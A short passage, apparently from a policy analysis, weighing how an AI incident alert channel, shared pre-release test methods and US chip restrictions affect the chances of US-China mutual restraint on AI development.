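The alert channel would mostly affect beliefs. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Uncertainty over which had happened pushed officials towards aggressive action in RAND's cyberattack exercise. If the governments later agreed to hold back, the channel could also prevent false alarms from ending the agreement, which would keep δ from falling. But a government won't use the channel to reveal a project it wants to hide, so the channel can't replace verification.

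Exchanging test methods could have a larger effect if it led both governments to see the same dangers. Shared evidence would reduce each side's doubt about how the other judges the risk, and evidence of a serious common danger would make mutual restraint more valuable. Pre-release tests would reveal less about systems a country never intended to release.

The chip restrictions may work against these efforts. By slowing China, they could reduce what the United States would lose by holding back alone, but they give Chinese leaders more reason to fear that a pause would leave them permanently behind. China would then need more confidence in American restraint before agreeing to pause, and exchanging test methods and incident warnings would do little to reduce the loss it fears.
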